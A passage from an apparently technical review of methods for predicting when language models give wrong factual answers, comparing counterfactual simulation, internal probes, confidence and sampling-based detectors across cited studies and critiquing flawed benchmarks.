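| Confidence in the first tokens, temperature 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Confidence, best of four versions | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
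| Probe at the last token of the prompt | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Probe on the country variable | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Value probing | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The versions of confidence differ in which tokens they count and in the temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. The second row reports the best version for each column. That version changes from column to column, and a user could not have known which to choose without seeing the errors, so the row overstates how well confidence would predict errors in practice.

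Counterfactual simulation did about equally well in all three formats, which is the main result in its favour. The ordinary probe at the end of the prompt was nearly as good in the standard format, but its score fell by 0.09 with the Japanese labels. Confidence did well on the Japanese-label prompts. The gap between it and counterfactual simulation there was only 0.03, and each score had a standard deviation of about 0.02.

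With the Suriname examples, the gap to the best version of confidence grew to 0.19. This is the most extreme of seven variants, each with both examples from a different country:

| Country of both examples | Share correct | Confidence, best of four versions | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| China | 88% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Italy | 87% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| India | 85% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
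| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.74 | 0.93 |

In the four cases where the format damaged the answers least, counterfactual simulation was ahead by less than 0.02 or not at all. It had a larger lead only when the format did more damage. Forecasts are most useful in those cases, but the Suriname result alone would overstate the typical gain.

One plausible explanation is that the model sometimes copies the country from the examples. If it answers "Suriname" for Tilburg because both examples did, its confidence may be high even though the state at "Tilburg" still indicates the Netherlands. Counterfactual simulation would detect that mismatch. The failure would then occur after enrichment, and the method would be working as the recall account suggests. This would be easy to check by counting how many of the errors were "Suriname" and seeing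 whether the advantage over confidence disappears when they are excluded.

### How much comes from knowing where to look?

The probe on the country variable and the probe at the end of the prompt differ only in which part of the state they read. Both have an AUROC of 0.90 in the ordinary format, so that score doesn't distinguish them. In the altered formats, the probe on the country variable stayed at 0.91 and 0.92, while the probe at the end of the prompt fell to 0.81 and 0.86.

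Most of the robustness on city questions therefore seems to come from finding the right location, and simulation adds 0.01 to 0.03. This means a user with enough scored answers could get most of the benefit without the insertions. Mechanistic knowledge still helped, because the causal test identified a location that accuracy on ordinary prompts would not have singled out.

Counterfactual simulation may have been at a disadvantage in this comparison. At 90% accuracy, the model would get only about 310 of the 3,125 cities wrong with any one example, but each of the three samples contains 2,048 wrong answers in the ordinary format. So the same difficult cities must recur with different examples. A probe could have learned which cities are hard, unless Huang and colleagues kept each city out of either the training set or the test set. Counterfactual simulation has less opportunity to do this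 because it learns its subspace only from correct answers.

Value probing did badly on the city questions, with an AUROC of 0.60 even in the ordinary format. On the other four tasks it scored between 0.77 and 0.89. The variables in those tasks have only two to four values, so the large number of countries may be the problem. The model's internal state for a city can lie near the classifier's boundary between Peru and Bolivia even when the model answers correctly, and a classifier with 158 options has many such boundaries.

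### When the advantage shrinks

Counterfactual simulation had the highest AUROC in eight of the ten altered formats. For example, when the PriceTag prompts used a different currency symbol, it reached 0.86, while the best version of confidence and the probe at the end of the prompt both reached 0.63. But on longer passages in the Harry Potter task, confidence reached 0.93 and counterfactual simulation 0.86.

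On MMLU, the most instructive case of little or no gain, counterfactual simulation scored 0.79 and confidence 0.81 in the ordinary format. When the prompt included a misleading fifth option, counterfactual simulation scored 0.81 and confidence 0.77. Huang and colleagues attribute the weak result to their limited knowledge of the mechanism. Questions about international law and abstract algebra share only the multiple-choice layout, so the only variable in the diagram is the position of the chosen option. That variable can show that the model chose option B, but not how it reached that answer. The misleading option interferes with the choice itself, which may be why counterfactual simulation did better when it was included.

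The same problem would limit the method on a varied set of factual questions. The city task tests only one relation, probably a favourable one, since the similar relation between landmarks and countries had a high linearity score in Lu and colleagues' tests. DAS searches for linear subspaces, so it may work less well on a less linear relation, such as that between companies and chief executives. Each new relation would also need its own search, which requires many correct answers to learn from.

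Huang and colleagues chose prompts on which the model does well, because a model that mostly guesses has no systematic procedure to find. They also removed invalid replies, such as "not a valid city", which made up less than 10% of the total. The results therefore apply to occasional errors in a task the model has largely mastered, and provide little evidence about topics on which it usually fails.

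Counterfactual simulation also takes a lot of computation. Confidence requires one forward pass for each token of the answer, while counterfactual simulation requires one for each token on every known prompt. With 16 known prompts, for example, checking one answer means generating 16 more. Huang and colleagues didn't run the method on Llama-3-70B-Instruct because of the computation required. The best version of confidence reached 0.90 on that model's city questions in the ordinary format, compared with 0.84 on the 8B model, so there may be less room for improvement in larger models.

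The version of the score can matter as much as the method. On Llama-2-13B-chat, comparing whole answers gave an AUROC of 0.88 in the ordinary format, but using the probability of the first tokens gave 0.61, slightly worse than using the model's confidence.

### Passing the causal test without predicting errors

If the theory is right, subspaces that control the answer more reliably should also predict errors better. Huang and colleagues found that AUROC generally rose with interchange accuracy until interchange accuracy was close to 1. Some subspaces in early layers controlled the answer very well but predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early variables easily, whether or not its final answer is right.

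For example, suppose that a subspace in an early layer holds only a city's name. If we inserted "Kraków" into that subspace while the model processed a prompt about Lyon, the later layers would look up Kraków's country and the model would answer "Poland". The intervention would pass the causal test even though the model had not yet retrieved the country at that layer.

Geiger and colleagues had already found such a case in a model they trained to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word, as with "dog" and "mammal". Using DAS, they found a subspace with an interchange accuracy of 100% for the relation between the two words. Closer inspection showed that it held the identities of the words, not the relation between them. A perfect score therefore doesn't establish that a subspace holds the result of a computation, since it may instead hold the inputs needed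 to compute that result.

### Results from other tasks

No study appears to have repeated the experiment on factual questions. The closest follow-up, *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026), tested whether internal signals could predict a model's errors in judging code. Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then judged with a single "Yes" or "No" whether each program was correct. The researchers ran the programs to find out which judgments were wrong.

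They trained the predictors on programs in one of three languages (Python, C++ or Java) and tested them on another. For Qwen3-Coder, counterfactual simulation and value probing both scored 0.73, compared with 0.67 for an ordinary probe and 0.64 for confidence. Value probing beat the best non-causal method by an average of 0.04 (± 0.02). For gpt-oss, neither causal method significantly beat the best alternative.

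Every predictor did worse when the kind of programming problem changed. When Campos and colleagues trained on algorithmic puzzles and tested on practical tasks that use software libraries, the trained methods for Qwen3-Coder scored between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, while confidence scored 0.55. When the training and test tasks were swapped, the two causal methods scored 0.68 and 0.70, about the same as confidence at 0.67. The robustness that Huang and colleagues reported therefore held for one model and one kind of change, but not in general.

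The predictors were also better at identifying difficult problems than at identifying wrong verdicts. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, AUROC in the language test fell to about 0.62 for all the trained methods on Qwen3-Coder. KEEN is similarly limited in distinguishing between questions about the same subject.

For Qwen3-Coder, reading the subspace worked as well as inserting it into other prompts, so the intervention itself wasn't necessary. This agrees with the result for the probe on the country variable. The direction of the subspace did matter, since the learned subspace scored 0.70 to 0.75 in the language test, while random subspaces of the same size scored 0.48 to 0.61.

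High interchange accuracy again did not guarantee good error prediction. In layers 17 to 21 of gpt-oss, interventions produced the intended verdict 91–95% of the time, but value probing in those layers scored only 0.52 to 0.58. Campos and colleagues recommend choosing a subspace by how well it predicts correctness on held-out answers. This is sensible for a practical detector, but it uses scored errors to choose the subspace, which makes the forecast a weaker test of the mechanism.

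Huang and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that only features the model uses can reliably predict its behavior. Two other studies count against this. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, looked for directions in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's activations that separate true statements from false ones. Some worked across many kinds of statement, but steering the model along the most general direction made its answers slightly worse. Steering along directions specific to one kind of statement had more useful effects, so the most general direction was not the one with the clearest causal role.

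*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examines models trained on formal-language and grammar tasks. Certain attention patterns predicted which models would apply a hierarchical rule to new inputs, but interventions suggested that the same patterns suppressed that behavior. A feature can apparently predict that a model will use a procedure without helping the model carry it out.

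*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that may provide a broader test. Entrants predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad mathematics problem will still succeed when the problem is altered. In preliminary tests, where guessing would give 50%, a probe on internal states was right 58% of the time and a classifier using confidence signals from the model's reasoning was right 69% of the time. The margins of error were about 8 and 10 points, so it is uncertain which method is more accurate.

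## Which errors escape these signals, and why?

A low KEEN score, weak attention to a constraint and a failed counterfactual simulation are signs that something went wrong during recall. But a model can enrich the subject, pass the information on and extract an attribute in the usual way, and still give a false answer. For example, a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago may be using the same strong association with the city that would give the right answer about where he taught law.

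### Normal recall, false answer

Chi Seng Cheang and colleagues studied such errors in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. They used Wikidata to write 12,293 prompts, each asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, and gave them to LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They chose these relations because each has a single answer that is hard to guess from the person's name. LLaMA answered 3,506 of the prompts (29%) correctly.

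To sort the errors, they blocked attention from the last position to the subject's name and measured how much the model's output changed. If it hardly changed, the answer did not depend much on whom the question was about. They compared the token probabilities before blocking, $P$, with those after it, $Q$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_t P_t \log\frac{P_t}{M_t} + \tfrac12\sum_t Q_t \log\frac{Q_t}{M_t}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q).$$

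The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and largest when they have no tokens in common. Errors with a divergence above the average for correct answers count as associated hallucinations, and the rest as unassociated hallucinations. LLaMA produced 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated hallucinations, so 16% of its errors were associated, compared with 14% of Mistral's.

Inside LLaMA, associated errors look much like correct answers. By layer 25 of 32, the vectors at the last position have an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, compared with about 0.5 among unassociated errors. For unassociated errors, little information about the person has reached the last position, so the vectors mostly reflect the prompts' shared wording, which makes them easy for a probe to recognise.

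Cheang and colleagues then tested how well various signals separate each type of error from correct answers. They trained a separate probe for each type, using 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers, and tested it on 200 of each. These are the AUROC values for LLaMA:

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Subject's vector, as in KEEN | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject, as in SAT Probe | 0.58 | 0.92 |
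| Vector at the last token of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Confidence | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Subject popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Every signal works well on unassociated errors, but confidence and popularity are no better than guessing on associated ones. The probe at the last token does somewhat better on associated errors, but not well enough to give a useful warning. At one threshold, it caught 60% of them but also flagged 32% of the correct answers.

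Training the model to decline questions had the same limitation. After LLaMA learned to decline questions that had led to unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind. But it declined questions that had led to associated errors about as often as questions it had previously answered correctly (28% and 29.5%). Training it directly on associated errors raised the refusal rate for them to only 33%.

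### How much do the labels build in?

The low score for attention is partly a result of how the researchers sorted the errors. They counted an error as associated only if blocking attention to the subject had a large effect, so weak attention is unlikely to reveal it. The threshold makes this worse because it is the average effect for correct answers. Every associated error is above it, so these errors depend on the subject more than the many correct answers that must fall below it. A lower threshold would also have increased the share of errors counted as associated.

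Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that the attention result is expected given their labels, and they offer two other interventions as independent evidence. They corrupted the vectors layer by layer, in one case at the subject's tokens and in the other at the last position. Both interventions affected associated errors about as much as correct answers, and affected unassociated errors much less.

This is only a partial answer, because information about the subject can reach the last position only through attention. An answer that changes when attention to the name is blocked should therefore usually change when the name's vector is corrupted too. The result for confidence may have a similar problem, because a distribution concentrated on one name can shift much further than one spread over dozens, so the sorting rule probably favours confident errors.

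Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) provide better support in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, where they controlled the strength of the associations. They invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birth city and an employer, and trained small models on texts describing half of these people. Each attribute had probability $\rho$ of being the one assigned to the person's surname, and otherwise it was random. When $\rho$ is 0, the surname is useless and the model has to remember the person, but at 0.9 it can guess confidently about someone who never appeared in its training data.

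Wang and colleagues tested five kinds of detector, including an attention score and a linear probe. Some did well when $\rho$ was 0, but their performance dropped sharply as $\rho$ rose. The same happened when they trained an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model on the invented facts. Stronger associations also made models less likely to decline questions about unknown people, and increasing the model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help.

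They found a similar pattern in larger models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Nobody knows the strength of the associations in these models' training data, so the researchers estimated it from Wikipedia:

$$J = \frac{\text{articles that mention both the question's entities and the answer's}}{\text{articles that mention either}}.$$

Here $J$ depends on the answer the model gave most often in ten attempts, so computing it doesn't require the correct answer. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, all the detectors got worse as $J$ increased, and most were barely better than chance in the highest of five $J$ groups. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 reported higher confidence and gave more consistent answers as $J$ increased. Questions with higher $J$ may differ in other ways too, but the result does not depend on blocking attention.

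Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about simplified learners that helps explain the pattern. Suppose that 99% of the cases in some region have the label +1 and 1% have the label −1. The average label is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and a learner that generalises well will predict about 0.98 for new cases in that region. No confidence threshold below 0.98 can separate what it has memorised from what it is guessing. In the theorem, every answer about a new case counts as a hallucination, although 99% of these guesses would be right. The factual errors are the rare exceptions, and the learner gives them the same confidence as the correct guesses.

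### One detector, several scores

A detector's overall AUROC depends on which errors are in the test set. AUROC is an average over pairs of an error and a correct answer, and each error belongs to one type. If a share $a$ of the errors are associated, a single fixed score therefore has

$$\text{AUROC} = a\,A_{\text{associated}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{unassociated}}.$$

Using the values for attention, 0.58 and 0.92, gives these results:

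| Errors in the test set | Share associated | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA's errors on all the prompts | 16% | 0.87 |
| LLaMA's errors on the most popular subjects | 29% | 0.82 |
| An invented set, mostly associated | 70% | 0.68 |

The share in the second row comes from Cheang and colleagues' analysis of popularity, in which 52% of answers about the most popular subjects were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. The 70% in the last row is invented, though it is close to the 68% of Llama-2 errors that Yu and colleagues assigned to the late site using a different rule.

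These figures are only an illustration. The published values come from probes trained separately for each type, and a single probe might do worse on both. Probes trained on a mixture of the two types had an AUROC of about 0.8, compared with about 0.9 for unassociated errors alone. The values could also change with popularity.

The mix of associated and unassociated errors affects comparisons between models. If a new model has learned more about obscure people and makes fewer unassociated errors, a larger share of its errors will be associated. The same detector then gets a lower AUROC, even if it detects each type equally well. Detecting every unassociated error would also not make the remaining answers reliable. With LLaMA, it would leave 3,506 correct answers and 1,406 errors, so 29% of the unflagged answers would be wrong.

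The scores also change when errors are divided differently. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They asked each question in many equivalent wordings, with several instructions and sampling settings. They called the original error a "semantic illusion" if any version produced the right answer, "expressed uncertainty" if none did but the model expressed uncertainty at least once, and a "confabulation" otherwise.

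When one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", the share of errors classed as confabulations fell from 36% to 4%, and the share classed as expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. The detectors received only the original question, not these variations. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed an average of 31% of the expressed-uncertainty errors and 50% of the remaining confabulations. The size of this gap is uncertain because results varied widely between detectors, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points for confabulations. Among the uncertainty signals, those from internal states detected confabulations best.

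Kim and colleagues did not test whether the answer depended on the subject, so a confabulation could be an associated or an unassociated hallucination. Their results do show that a detector can score well overall by catching errors that the model would have avoided if invited to admit uncertainty.

### Confident errors on known facts

Some associated hallucinations may be false beliefs. If a model has learned the wrong name for someone's father, its recall could work perfectly and still produce an error. Models also make confident errors about facts they normally get right.

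Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, looked for errors on facts that Llama, Mistral and Gemma models already knew, using questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They counted a fact as known if the model answered correctly all six times, once with its most probable answer and five times with random sampling. When they changed the surrounding prompt but kept the question the same, the models got between 3.7% and 13.9% of the known facts wrong.

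For example, Llama-3.1-8B normally gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it gave "Arctic fox" when the prompt asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses.

Simhi and colleagues adjusted the models' activations in a direction associated with correct answers to check whether the models still had the right information. This corrected 13–21% of the errors on known facts, depending on the model and prompt, but only 5–7% of the errors on facts the model had never gotten right. The difference supports their distinction between the two groups, although most of the errors on known facts remained.

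Depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty, between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Any imperfect threshold will leave some errors on the wrong side, so this range does not show that these errors are a distinct kind.

The stronger evidence is that the same questions tend to cause confident errors under different prompts. An earlier paper, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), compared Llama-3.1-8B's confident errors on TriviaQA under two prompts. Of the questions that caused a confident error under either prompt, 27% did so under both, compared with an overlap of about 4% for randomly chosen errors. Random variation in certainty therefore cannot explain all confident errors.

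Instruction tuning seems to make confidence a less useful signal for these errors. In the base version of Mistral, about 20% of them had a probability of at least 0.5. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9.

A score based only on the subject's name can't separate the two prompts about Greenland, just as it can't separate the two about Isaac Barrow, but other internal signals may do better. In *HACK*, methods based on certainty did much worse on confident errors than on errors in general, while linear probes did only slightly worse. Probes trained on errors from one kind of prompt also did less than five percentage points worse on errors from another kind.

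This is evidence that internal states can contain signs of a confident error. These errors may be easier to detect than false beliefs because the model also has the right answer available, and the two answers may compete. However, the probes in the test across prompts read the last token of the answer, so they may have classified the answer itself. The results don't show that anyone could have predicted the error before the model answered.

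### Facts that are stored but not recalled

In larger models, failures to retrieve stored facts may be much more common than missing facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact is that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model might be able to say where Oasis first played but not which band played its first gig there.

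The researchers used only the model's answers to measure whether a fact was encoded, meaning stored somewhere in the model. They gave the model the Wikipedia text up to the point where the fact's object appears, typically about 100 words, and asked it to complete the statement. In a second task, they replaced the final sentence with a question. They sampled eight answers for each task and counted the fact as encoded if most of the gradable answers were correct on at least one task. The model had to answer without thinking, that is, without first generating reasoning.

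Their test of knowledge was stricter. Without the Wikipedia text, the model had to answer four questions about the fact, two in each direction, and get each right most of the time. They ran it with and without thinking.

Leading models from 2025, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% directly, and 11–12% even with thinking. Failures to recall encoded facts made up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors. In the smaller Gemma 3 family, by contrast, the 1-billion-parameter model failed to encode 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter model failed to encode 23%.

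Some of the gap between encoding and knowledge comes from the definitions. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but as knowing the fact only if it passes all four questions. Questions in the reverse direction are also harder. Among the facts that GPT-5 had encoded, it directly recalled 82.9% in the original direction and 74% in reverse. A user who asks only in the easier direction would therefore see a lower failure rate than the 26–34%. The Wikipedia text could also help the model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

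If these models have encoded nearly all the facts, a signal that detects only missing facts will miss most of their errors. But a probe like KEEN wouldn't necessarily fail. A model that can complete a sentence with a fact after 100 words of relevant text has that fact stored in its weights, but enrichment could still fail to add it to the subject's vector when a short question mentions the name. Calderon and colleagues did not measure internal signals, so their results can't distinguish failed enrichment from failed extraction.

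Familiarity may also remain useful for predicting errors, because rare subjects still carry a higher risk of error even when the model has stored the relevant facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most popular fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least popular fifth. Among the encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6% of those from the most popular pages and 63.3% of those from the least popular.

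These recall failures also aren't necessarily associated hallucinations. A model that can't retrieve Oasis might name another band with strong links to the Boardwalk, or it might choose a band almost at random. According to Cheang and colleagues' results, the second kind of answer would be much easier to detect.

Thinking can turn an early warning into a false alarm. It recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the models designed to use it could not recall directly. A signal measured at the end of the question might correctly show that the model can't yet retrieve a fact, but the model could then retrieve it while thinking and answer correctly.

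## Do mechanistic signals beat black-box detectors and ordinary probes?

People can look for a model's errors without a theory of how it recalls facts. A user can ask the same question ten times and see whether the answers agree, or ask the model how sure it is. A researcher with access to the model's activations can train a probe on whichever ones predict errors best. A mechanistic signal is worth the extra effort only if it catches errors that these methods miss, or if it works earlier, with less compute, or on unfamiliar questions.

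### The rival methods

Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, measures disagreement among sampled answers. The model answers a question several times, often ten, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. A language model then groups the answers that mean the same thing, so that "Granada" and "It's in Granada" count as one. If a share $p_c$ of the answers falls into group $c$, the score is

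$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c.$$

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model makes every time. Suppose seven of ten answers place the Alhambra in Seville and three correctly place it in Granada. The entropy is 0.61, a moderate warning. If all ten answers name Seville, the entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers.

SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method, also takes extra samples, but it checks whether they contradict one particular answer. It has the same blind spot.

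Stated confidence is what the model reports when someone asks how sure it is. In one version, the model must reply "yes" or "no" when asked whether it can answer a question, and the probability of "no" is the risk score. In another, called P(True), the model gets its own answer as input and evaluates whether it is true.

An ordinary correctness probe reads activations chosen for how well they predict errors, with no claim about their role in recall. Hadas Orgad and colleagues found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that the useful signal is mostly at particular tokens. Their probes did badly on datasets that required different skills from the training data.

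### Timing, labels and cost

The table counts only the computation needed beyond writing the answer. Each token takes one forward pass (a run through all the layers), so ten extra answers of five tokens each take 50 passes.

| Method | What it uses | Earliest forecast | Labels for training | Extra cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Token probabilities | As the model answers | None | None |
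| Stated confidence | The model's report about itself | Before or after the answer, depending on the version | None | About one pass |
| SelfCheckGPT | Text of sampled answers | After the answer | None | Ten answers, plus checks for contradiction |
| Semantic entropy | Text of sampled answers | After sampling | None | Ten answers, plus grouping by meaning |
| Ordinary probe on the question | Activations at the prompt | Before the answer | Scored answers | Almost none |
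| Ordinary probe on the answer | Activations at the answer | After the answer | Scored answers | Almost none |
| KEEN | Vectors at the subject's name | Before the question, if the subject is known | Scored answers about other subjects | One short pass per subject |
| SAT Probe | Attention to the constraint | Before the answer, sometimes halfway through the layers | Scored answers and marked constraints | Almost none |
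| Lens curve (Jiang and colleagues) | First output token's probability at each layer | After the first token | Scored answers | Output layer applied at every layer |
| Value probing | Causally identified subspace | Before the answer | Mostly correct answers | Almost none |
| Counterfactual simulation | The same subspace, inserted into known prompts | After the answer | Mostly correct answers | 16 answers, with 16 known prompts |

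For any of these methods, choosing a sensible threshold for warnings also takes some scored answers.

The natural baseline for KEEN, SAT Probe and value probing is a probe that uses only the question. Semantic entropy is a poor comparison for them because it needs several finished answers. Counterfactual simulation should be compared with sampling methods such as semantic entropy, since it also runs after the answer and takes about as much compute or more.

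### Probes that forecast before the answer

Most probes learn from one right-or-wrong label per question, although a model that samples its answers may get the same question right seven times and wrong three times. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, sampled ten answers to each training question and used the share of wrong ones, here 0.3, as a "soft" target. Their probe also learns which parts of the prompt to read. It averages the vectors $h_j$ of the prompt's tokens with weights that depend on a learned vector $q$,

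$$\hat{h} = \sum_j \alpha_j h_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot h_j)}{\sum_k \exp(q \cdot h_k)},$$

and a logistic regression turns $\hat{h}$ into a risk score. They call this an attention probe, but the weights belong to the probe and have nothing to do with the model's own attention heads.

They tested five Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of up to 9 billion parameters. For SQuAD, they trained on 8,456 questions and tested on 1,057. For Natural Questions and HotpotQA, they trained on 6,000 and tested on 1,500. These are AUROC values averaged over the five models:

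| Signal | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the question and passage | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Stated confidence | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Linear probe | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Attention probe, ordinary labels | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Attention probe, soft targets | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Attention probe, soft targets, reading the answer | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Waiting until the model had answered improved the forecast by at most 0.07 on average. Much of the signal is therefore present before the model writes anything. Asking the model about its confidence was almost useless.

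But every prompt included a passage that the model was supposed to take the answer from, so these probes predict failures to read the passage correctly at least as much as failures of recall. The linear probe was also a weak baseline, because it averaged all the prompt's last-layer vectors equally. Some of the attention probe's lead may come simply from using more informative vectors.

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) tests its method on closed-book TriviaQA questions, school mathematics (GSM8K) and medical multiple choice (MedQA). PEP inserts into the prompt a few trainable vectors that act like invented words, and trains them together with a linear probe while the model's weights stay fixed. On TriviaQA, with 10,000 training and 17,944 test questions, PEP scored 0.86 on Qwen3-8B, and an ordinary linear probe that read the finished answer scored 0.76. On Qwen3-32B,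 the scores were 0.87 and 0.76.

PEP also worked before the model answered. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, it beat the linear probe that read the finished answer. The inserted vectors usually worked best at the start of the prompt, but there they change every later state, so the model has to process the question a second time.

PEP did poorly on tasks it wasn't trained on. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained it on two datasets and tested it on the third, using Gemma 3 12B, it scored 0.63 on TriviaQA and about 0.52 on the other two. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had more success with linear probes trained on trivia questions, which also predicted errors on other knowledge datasets better than black-box methods and stated confidence did. Moving from one set of factual questions to another is probably easier than moving from trivia to arithmetic.

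Mrykhin and Malykh also used one model's activations to judge another model's answers. The best detector was usually the largest model, Qwen3-32B, even when a different model had written the answer. The larger model may simply encode more of the correct answers. A probe can therefore detect errors well without measuring how they arose.

*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) tests how well linear probes work when the language changes. Singh made "Hinglish" questions by swapping English words for some content words in 2,242 Hindi questions and their passages. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, probes that read the last token before the answer scored 0.88 to 0.92 on Hinglish after training on English, and 0.94 to 0.95 after training on Hindi.

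These scores overstate how well the probes predict errors. The Hindi-trained probes' training data included every test question in its original wording. The grading measured word overlap with a reference answer, so a correct answer in the wrong language would have counted as an error. Mistral got only 17 of the 2,242 Hindi answers right by this measure, compared with 61% of the English ones. Some of the probes may have been predicting the language of the reply rather than its correctness. In English, where right and wrong answers were more evenly balanced, probes at the same position scored only 0.76 to 0.77.

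### Scores that shrink on closer inspection

Several recent re-evaluations found similar problems in widely used tests of error detectors. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) examined how studies mark answers. Many count an answer as correct if it shares enough words with a reference answer, measured by a score called ROUGE. A long correct answer can fail this test because most of its words are not in the reference, so a detector that responds to length will seem to detect errors.

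When Janiak and colleagues had a language model grade the answers by meaning instead, most scores for Mistral fell. On Natural Questions, perplexity, a form of confidence averaged over the answer's tokens, fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and semantic entropy from 0.84 to 0.73.

Answer length remained a strong baseline even with better grading. When the prompt included five example answers, the variation in length among ten sampled answers had an average AUROC of 0.75 on Llama, close to 0.77 for semantic entropy. Perplexity reached 0.78 from a single answer. But on Mistral, semantic entropy scored 0.73 and perplexity only 0.64, so whether the extra samples are worthwhile depends on the model.

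The benchmarks themselves can also reveal which answers are wrong. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets and found that four of the datasets put both a correct and a false answer into the prompt. On one of them, HaluEval, a text-similarity measure reached an AUROC of 0.98 with no access to the model. A probe developed for the paper scored 0.96 on HaluEval, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

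Hussain and Kantarcioglu treated another dataset, HaluBench, as free of this problem. Trained probes scored 0.91 there on Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.54 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.60 for P(True). The probes may have been detecting long answers, which weakens what would otherwise be the best evidence for ordinary probes over black-box methods. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) found that 10,000 of HaluBench's 14,900 test examples were copied from HaluEval. False answers in HaluEval average 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3. On the copied examples, six surface features of the answer, such as its length and its use of negation, were enough to score 0.97.

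Random splits inflate scores in a different way. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When the Wrong Key Wins* using ScientistQA, a dataset with several questions about each scientist. An ordinary probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.90 when they split the questions at random, but 0.77 when they kept all the questions about each scientist on the same side of the split. Most of the difference probably comes from the probe recognising scientists it saw in training.

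Even a probe that has never seen the subjects of the test questions can learn which types of question are hard. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) found that Llama-3-8B got nearly every ParaRel question right in some domains and nearly every one wrong in others. Yu and colleagues' 70.7% accuracy was measured on the same dataset. Incomplete answer lists can also make some types of question look harder than they are. If the only accepted field for Daniel Bernoulli is physics, "mathematics" counts as an error, and a probe can learn that answers to questions about people's fields are often marked wrong.

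To isolate what a predictor learns from the model, Seo and colleagues subtract the score it could get from the question alone:

$$\text{model's contribution} \approx A(\text{question and model}) - A(\text{question}),$$

where $A$ is a measure such as AUROC. If the type of question alone gives 0.80 and the full probe reaches 0.85, only 0.05 of the score reflects anything specific to the model.

### What a signal adds

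A fair comparison would test every method on the same questions and use the same correctness labels, assigned by a grader that accepts different wordings of a correct answer. It would keep the test subjects and relations out of the training data and compare only predictions made at the same moment. It would also tune the competing methods as carefully as the new one, because an untuned probe on the last layer is easy to beat.

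Even then, separate AUROC scores don't show whether a mechanistic signal improves on confidence and popularity. Let $c$ be confidence, $v$ popularity and $s$ the mechanistic signal. A researcher fits two models of the probability of an error, $p$, on the same training questions:

$$\text{baseline:}\quad \log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 c + \beta_2 v$$

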